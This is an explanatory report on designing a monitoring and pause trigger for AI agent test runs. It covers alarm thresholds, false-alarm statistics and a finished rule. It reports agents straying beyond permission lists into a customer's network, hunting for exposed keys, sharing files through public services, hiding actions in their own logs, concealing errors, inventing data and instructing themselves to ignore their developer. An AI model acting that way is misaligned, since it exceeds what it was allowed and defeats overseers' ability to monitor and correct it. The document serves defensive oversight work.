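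Such an agency would need specialists whom the AI companies also want to hire, and it would have to work much faster than crash investigators, who often take a year or more. OpenAI had locked away the main model within about two weeks of the break-in, and the outside researchers could not run it. By the time a slow inquiry reported, the company would have replaced the model and the rules. The agency would need the power to preserve models and records from the first day, and a duty to publish early findings while developers could still use them.

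## Writing a trigger from an incident finding: a worked example

An invented developer's incident review contains this finding: "An alert about a test run was investigated and the run was allowed to continue." OpenAI's on-call staff made much the same decision on 27 June 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The invented developer's history and numbers are illustrative and are not OpenAI's.

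Each month the developer starts 10,000 test runs of unreleased models in sealed environments. Every run has a permission list, which sets out the systems its agents may use and what they may do there. One night in March, agents in a hacking test began to scan a file server that was not on their list. An alert reached the engineer on duty at 02:10. She traced it to the test, reasoned that such activity was expected in a hacking test, and let the run continue. Nine days later the agents used the server to enter a customer's network.

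### What the engineer knew

The finding hides who did what, so the reviewers begin by rebuilding the night from timestamps, before anyone proposes a rule.

| Time | What the records showed | What the engineer concluded | What people learned later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | Something is scanning a file server | A fault or an intruder | The agents already had a password for it |
| 02:25 | The traffic comes from a hacking test | The test is working as designed | The server could reach a customer's network |
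| 02:40 | Eleven other alerts are waiting | The run can continue | All eleven were harmless |

The eleven waiting alerts count in judging the engineer because she had to divide her attention among them, but nothing in the last column counts for or against her.

A developer can fill in such a table only if it has kept the records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends retaining activity logs, system documentation, and information about the tools an agent used. It sorts the causes of an incident into system factors such as training, contextual factors such as the task and the tools, and cognitive errors such as misunderstandings or bad decisions by the agent. In the March incident, the system factor was training that had rewarded persistence, the contextual factor was a task with no solution, and the cognitive error was that the agents treated the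 file server as part of their target. A reviewer who has to look for all three kinds of cause is less likely to stop at the first one.

The scheme explains why the agents scanned the server, but the finding concerns the engineer's decision. The aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues cite as a precedent fits that decision better. It looks for causes in the act, the conditions around it, supervision and the organisation. The engineer let the run continue while she had a full queue. Nobody checked the decisions made on her shift, and the company had no rule for a hacking test that strays from its target. A trigger can supply that rule, but the full queue needs a separate action item.

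### An observation that covers the next failure

The obvious observation, "a test agent scans the file server", would have caught the March incident but probably nothing else. Lunney and colleagues quote a Google colleague's adaptation of a line attributed to Mark Twain: "We rarely repeat incidents, but we sometimes have incidents that rhyme." The observation "an agent behaves suspiciously" covers everything, but it leaves the engineer to decide what is suspicious, which is why the run continued.

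The reviewers decide that the trigger applies when an agent uses, or tries to use, a system or credential outside its run's permission list, or uses a listed system in a way the list does not allow. They include "tries to" in the trigger so that it covers near misses.

Other companies' failures offer an easy way to test this wording. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that searched GitHub for exposed keys, uploaded task files to public hosting services, passed a workbook to other agents through such services, and used an internal package store as a message board. With sensible permission lists, the boundary observation would cover all four cases. The clause about misusing a listed system is needed for the message board, because agents had a legitimate use for the package store.

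The rule would miss the other two cases. In one, models tried to conceal mistakes and invent missing data. In the other, a model wrote itself instructions to ignore its developer's messages, and OpenAI found 27 summaries with such instructions. An agent can do either without leaving its permitted area. The developer should write a separate rule about deception, because extending this one to cover it would bring back the phrase "suspicious behaviour".

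### What to count

Agents at OpenAI had learned to disguise some of their actions in their own records, so the developer takes its data from the network gateway, which its agents cannot edit. The gateway data shows whether an agent contacted an unlisted system but not whether it misused a listed one, so a language model also reads the agents' actions. Together, the gateway data and the language model form a monitor that gives each run a score from 0 to 1.

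A high score is a reason to investigate, but it isn't proof. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for its customers, says the same about flags from the system it describes, yet that system can stop a conversation because of a single flag. That is reasonable if stopping does little harm and can be undone.

The developer also has to decide whether to count false alarms per step or per run. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false-alarm risk as the chance that a monitor raises an alarm at any step of a safe sequence. If the monitor wrongly flags one step in 100,000 and a run has 500 steps, the chance of at least one false alarm in the run is 1 − 0.99999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.5%, assuming that errors at different steps are independent. The developer therefore counts per run, because the per-step rate would make false alarms seem about 500 times rarer than the engineers on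 duty find them.

### Back-testing on quiet months

The reviewers next need the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless runs that the monitor flags. They cannot calculate it from the incident file, because the file covers one disastrous run and no harmless ones. Even a monitor that flagged every run would catch the March incident, and lowering the threshold can never make a monitor look worse on that file. A reviewer who studies only the incident will therefore tend to set the threshold too low.

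Collecting more failures doesn't solve the problem. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports on a detector tested on 165 runs, of which 144 (87%) had failed. Between 97% and 99% of its flags were correct, mainly because there were so few good runs to flag by mistake. At a setting that caught 63% of failures and wrongly flagged 10% of good runs, 25% of flags would be correct if one run in 20 failed, and 6% if one in 100 did.

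The reviewers draw 2,000 runs at random from months in which nobody reported a problem, and score them all. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, they can expect about ten flags. They mix the flagged runs with 40 unflagged ones and with parts of the March run from before the break-in, then remove the dates, scores and outcomes. An engineer from another team decides which runs crossed a boundary. Hiding the outcomes helps reduce hindsight bias.

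A sample of 200 would be too small. A monitor that wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless runs has a 37% chance of flagging none of the 200 (0.995²⁰⁰). Zero flags would also be consistent with a true rate as high as 1.5%, or 150 false alarms a month. With ten false alarms in 2,000 runs, the plausible range narrows to roughly 0.25% to 0.9%.

Staff can learn little from quiet months about how many real crossings the monitor misses, because 2,000 runs would contain only about one. They have to stage crossings and count how many it catches. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, as well as audits of current internal traffic. The people who tune the monitor should not see the staged crossings that will test it, because they could tune it to those cases and the results would then overstate how well it catches new ones.

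Even then, the estimate of the catch rate is less reliable than that of the false-alarm rate. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI has acknowledged it cannot yet confidently measure how much its monitors miss in open-ended real traffic. *CENTRY* (2026), a mathematical model of risk monitoring, includes a proof that the share of alarms over a long uneventful period settles at the true false-alarm rate, but the proof assumes that normal behaviour does not change. A new model's normal behaviour may be different, so the developer has to repeat the back-test for each new model.

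### When an alarm justifies a pause

Suppose 5 of the month's 10,000 runs cross a boundary, and the monitor catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest.

| Illustrative month | Runs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed a boundary | 5 | 4.5 |
| Did not | 9,995 | about 50 |
| Total | 10,000 | about 54.5 |

The chance that an alarm is real is 4.5 ÷ 54.5, or 8.3%. An engineer who says that an alarm is probably false is right, but that alone does not mean the run should continue.

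Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, c the cost of a needless pause, and L the loss that a timely pause prevents. If staff always pause, they waste (1 − p)c per alarm on average. If they never pause, they lose pL. Pausing is cheaper when pL is greater than (1 − p)c, which rearranges to:

p > c/(c + L)

If L is 50 times c, the right-hand side is 1/51, or about 2%. An alarm's 8.3% chance of being real is well above that, so the developer should pause. Over the month, pausing wastes about 50c on false alarms and prevents losses of 4.5 × 50c = 225c, a net gain of 175c.

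Most real crossings do little harm, so L has to be an average. It comes to 50c if one crossing in 20 leads to a disaster that causes a loss of 1,000c. That ratio is plausible. OpenAI's two-week training pause after the break-in at Hugging Face was as long as 84 four-hour pauses, and this comparison counts only lost time.

The result depends much more on how common real crossings are than on the share the monitor catches. If the monitor caught only half of them, an alarm would still have a 4.8% chance of being real. If real crossings were a tenth as common, at one every two months, the monitor would catch 0.45 a month and still raise 50 false alarms. The chance that an alarm is real would fall to 0.9%, below the 2% line, and pausing at every alarm would no longer be worthwhile. With the other figures unchanged, pausing at every alarm is worthwhile only above about 1.1 real crossings a month.

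In the rarer case, the developer should require a second signal before it pauses, such as an independent check of the gateway record. Suppose this check confirms 80% of real alarms and 10% of false ones. That leaves 0.36 real alarms and 5 false ones a month, so 6.7% are real and pausing is worthwhile again. However, the two checks together catch 72% of crossings instead of 90%. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) describes the same tradeoff in the surveillance of people, where stricter criteria flag fewer innocent people but miss more of the real targets. The gain also depends on the two checks making different mistakes, and two models that read the same log may well make the same ones.

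### Setting the threshold

The 90% and the 0.5% belong to one setting of the monitor. Others were available:

| Illustrative setting | Real crossings caught, of 5 | False alarms a month | Chance an alarm is real | Net gain from pausing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 4.9 | 300 | 1.6% | −55c |
| Middle threshold | 4.5 | 50 | 8.3% | 175c |
| High threshold | 3.0 | 5 | 37.5% | 145c |

Of the three thresholds, only the low one leaves the developer worse off than having no rule. A reviewer working from the incident alone would choose it because it catches the most.

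*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) sets out two ways to make this choice. A developer can declare its costs and benefits, as in the table, or it can set a budget for false alarms and catch as much as possible within it. The budget is easier to defend when people disagree about L. For example, if the staff on duty can properly investigate two alarms a day, the middle threshold stays within that budget, but the low one exceeds it.

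A budget alone can still mislead. *RESCUE* (2026) examined monitors that stop and reset a robot when it seems about to fail. One monitor caught 88% of failures, but it also interrupted 7.25% of the attempts that would have succeeded, and stopping was worthwhile only if that rate was no more than about 1%. Even for a perfect detector, the limit would have been only about 3%, because so much is lost by restarting a robot that was doing well. For the invented developer, stopping is worthwhile at a false-alarm rate of up to 2.25% (225c ÷ 9,995c) when five runs a month cross a boundary, but only up to 0.225% when one run does so every two months.

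### From an alarm to a restart

Since the calculation favours pausing at every alarm, staff don't need to repeat it for each one. The control system pauses the run as soon as the score passes the threshold, and people decide afterwards whether it may resume. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, the agents keep running while staff check the alarm. A developer that can't pause automatically would need that arrangement, but in this example it would only add risk.

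The pause covers every agent in the run because agents may share what they have found. The control system also cuts their network access and saves their state, which preserves evidence and lets a harmless run resume where it stopped.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) works through these choices for models already in public use. In its example, the threshold is evidence that someone has used a model to design a dangerous pathogen. The action is an emergency meeting and a decision to give most users an older model until the company fixes the problem. Having a fallback ready is a good idea because it makes the stop less disruptive. But the action starts with a meeting and has no deadline.

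Their advice on who has authority to act is more useful. They advise companies to automate a response where people would be too slow, and to plan a chain of command for when the top decision-makers are unavailable. They also describe the cord that lets any worker stop Toyota's production line. The invented developer borrows all three ideas. The head of research security owns the decision, a named deputy takes over if she does not answer, and any employee can pause a run by hand.

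The owner has four hours to decide, and the run stays paused if she misses that deadline. She may call an alarm false only if the event did not happen or the permission list allowed it.

After a real crossing, the restart condition requires staff to explain how the agents got out and why they tried. Staff then replay the run from a state saved just before the crossing, where the agents are most likely to try again. If the agents would still cross in 1% of replays, the chance of 300 clean replays is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A clean result therefore makes a rate of 1% or more unlikely, but it cannot show that the rate is zero.

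A restart can be partial. O'Brien and colleagues recount that during the Covid-19 vaccine trials, a safety board that had investigated an adverse event could recommend restarting the trial, keeping it stopped, or restarting slowly with more testing. The chief security officer can likewise allow a few agents back before the rest.

Quarterly drills give staff practice and test the equipment. In each drill, someone outside the team stages a crossing in a live run without warning the staff on duty, and records how long the pause and the decision take. If a drill fails, or if the monitor is down for more than an hour (a condition borrowed from the nuclear format), the tests are suspended until staff have repaired the fault.

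### Checking the draft against published criteria

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, offer a ready-made check. They drew up eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs attention across borders:

| Criterion | The draft rule |
|---|---|
| AI helped to cause the incident | Met, since an agent acts |
| The incident is within scope | Met for test runs only |
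| Some events call for escalation before any harm | Met |
| Related incidents count together | Missing |
| Harm has occurred, and it is severe | Not required |
| The incident spreads across borders | Missing |
| Damage in one country is permanent and affects others | Partly met by the restart condition |
| A near miss reveals a wider weakness | Met by "tries to" |

The lack of a criterion for related incidents is a real fault. The draft treats each run alone, so forty agents probing the same server in forty runs would produce forty separate decisions. Gomez and colleagues point to European Union rules that require banks and other financial firms to combine computer incidents that share a root cause. The developer adds a clause that combines alarms with a common cause into one case, including alarms the owner has dismissed.

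They also found that rules built around separate events miss constant, low-level harm. They recommend watching for an abnormal change in the rate. The developer normally confirms 4.5 crossings a month. If crossings are independent, ten or more would occur by chance in only about one month in 60, so ten or more in a month becomes a separate trigger. Agents copy each other, so crossings may not be independent, but that dependence would also be worth discovering.

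The draft dealt only with the developer's own systems, although the March incident ended in a customer's network. To meet the criterion about borders, the revision also says that if agents reach someone else's system, the developer must tell the owner.

The people who wrote these criteria also tested them, by talking through ten incidents, and other assessors might have judged some differently. One result bears directly on the March finding. OpenAI's systems had flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting, and the company allegedly did not alert the authorities. The criteria exclude this case because AI was a possible means of detection, not a cause. All eight criteria can therefore miss an alert that somebody saw and did not act on, so developers have to look for that failure themselves.

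### Gaming, fatigue and quiet revision

Staff under pressure can satisfy the rule without making anything safer. The easiest way is to write a permission list so broad that nothing falls outside it. Another is to dismiss inconvenient alarms as false. To guard against this, the developer can set the list before a run starts, log every change to it, and have someone outside the team recheck a random tenth of the dismissed alarms each month.

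Teams can exploit categories in the same way. Under OpenAI's voluntary reporting process, incidents ready for disclosure become public within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, but larger investigations take longer, according to Fried and Sabin. A team that wanted to delay bad news would have a reason to call its investigation large. OpenAI employees who think an incident should be public but are overruled can take the matter to senior leadership. The invented developer gives the same right to anyone who disagrees with a dismissal.

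Agents can game the measure too. The people who train models do not use the monitor's scores as a reward, because doing so could teach agents to hide their crossings. Staff also inspect a random sample of unflagged runs.

Alarm fatigue is harder to prevent because most of the alarms are false. With about 13 alarms a week, of which one on average is real, roughly one week in three contains no real alarm. For many security teams, the share of real alarms is far lower. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites one large centre where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. At that rate, pausing for every alert would be worthwhile only if L were at least about 10,000 times c.

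The automatic pause removes the worst effect of fatigue, since a tired engineer can no longer let a run continue by ignoring an alarm. She can still dismiss the alarm without reading it, but the staged crossings would reveal this, because dismissing one is clearly an error. The developer also sets a ceiling of 80 alarms a month. If there are more, the security committee must improve the monitor, add a second signal or hire more people, and record its choice.

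Quiet revision can happen without bad intent. A new version of the monitor may give a score of 0.6 to a run that the old version scored at 0.8, so an unchanged threshold of 0.7 would no longer catch it. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* suggests defining the threshold by the share of known good runs that exceed it. The developer writes "the score that 0.5% of harmless reference runs exceed" instead of a fixed number, and recalculates the score for each new version of the monitor.

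Deliberate changes need a record. OpenAI already promises to publicly acknowledge any use of its waiver, and the invented developer requires a little more. Anyone who wants a looser threshold must run the old and new versions on the same records and share both results with all staff. The change takes effect 30 days later, so a manager can't relax the rule for a test that is already going badly.

### The finished trigger

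> 1. A crossing occurs when an agent in a test run uses, or tries to use, a system or credential outside the run's permission list, or uses a listed system in a way the list does not allow. This rule applies to every crossing, whether or not anyone has suffered harm.
> 2. The monitor scores each run from the gateway record and the agents' actions. The threshold is the score that 0.5% of harmless reference runs exceed.
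> 3. When a run passes the threshold, the control system pauses all its agents within one minute, cuts their network access and saves their state. Any employee may also pause a run.
> 4. The head of research security decides within four hours whether the alarm is false. If she has not answered within 30 minutes, her deputy decides. Neither may work on the test.
> 5. An alarm is false only if the event did not happen or the permission list allowed it. Knowing its cause is not enough.
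> 6. The run stays paused until one of them decides, and resumes if the alarm is false.
> 7. After a real crossing, the test restarts only when the chief security officer has seen 300 replays with no crossing and has accepted in writing an account of how the agents crossed, why they tried and what they took. She may limit the restart to a few agents.
> 8. Alarms with a common cause, including dismissed alarms, form one case. Ten confirmed crossings in a month pause all tests of the models involved until the security committee has met.
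> 9. If agents reach another organisation's system, the head of research security informs that organisation within 24 hours.
> 10. All test runs stop if the monitor is down for more than an hour. A drill takes place every quarter, and a failed drill stops all test runs until staff have repaired the fault.
> 11. Each month, an auditor from outside the team rechecks a tenth of dismissed alarms and a sample of unflagged runs. If there are more than 80 alarms in a month, the security committee must act and record what it did.
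> 12. Anyone who proposes a looser rule publishes back-tests of both versions to all staff, and the change takes effect 30 days later. The committee reviews the rule on 1 October and before tests of any new model begin. If confirmed crossings fall below one a month, the committee considers requiring a second signal.
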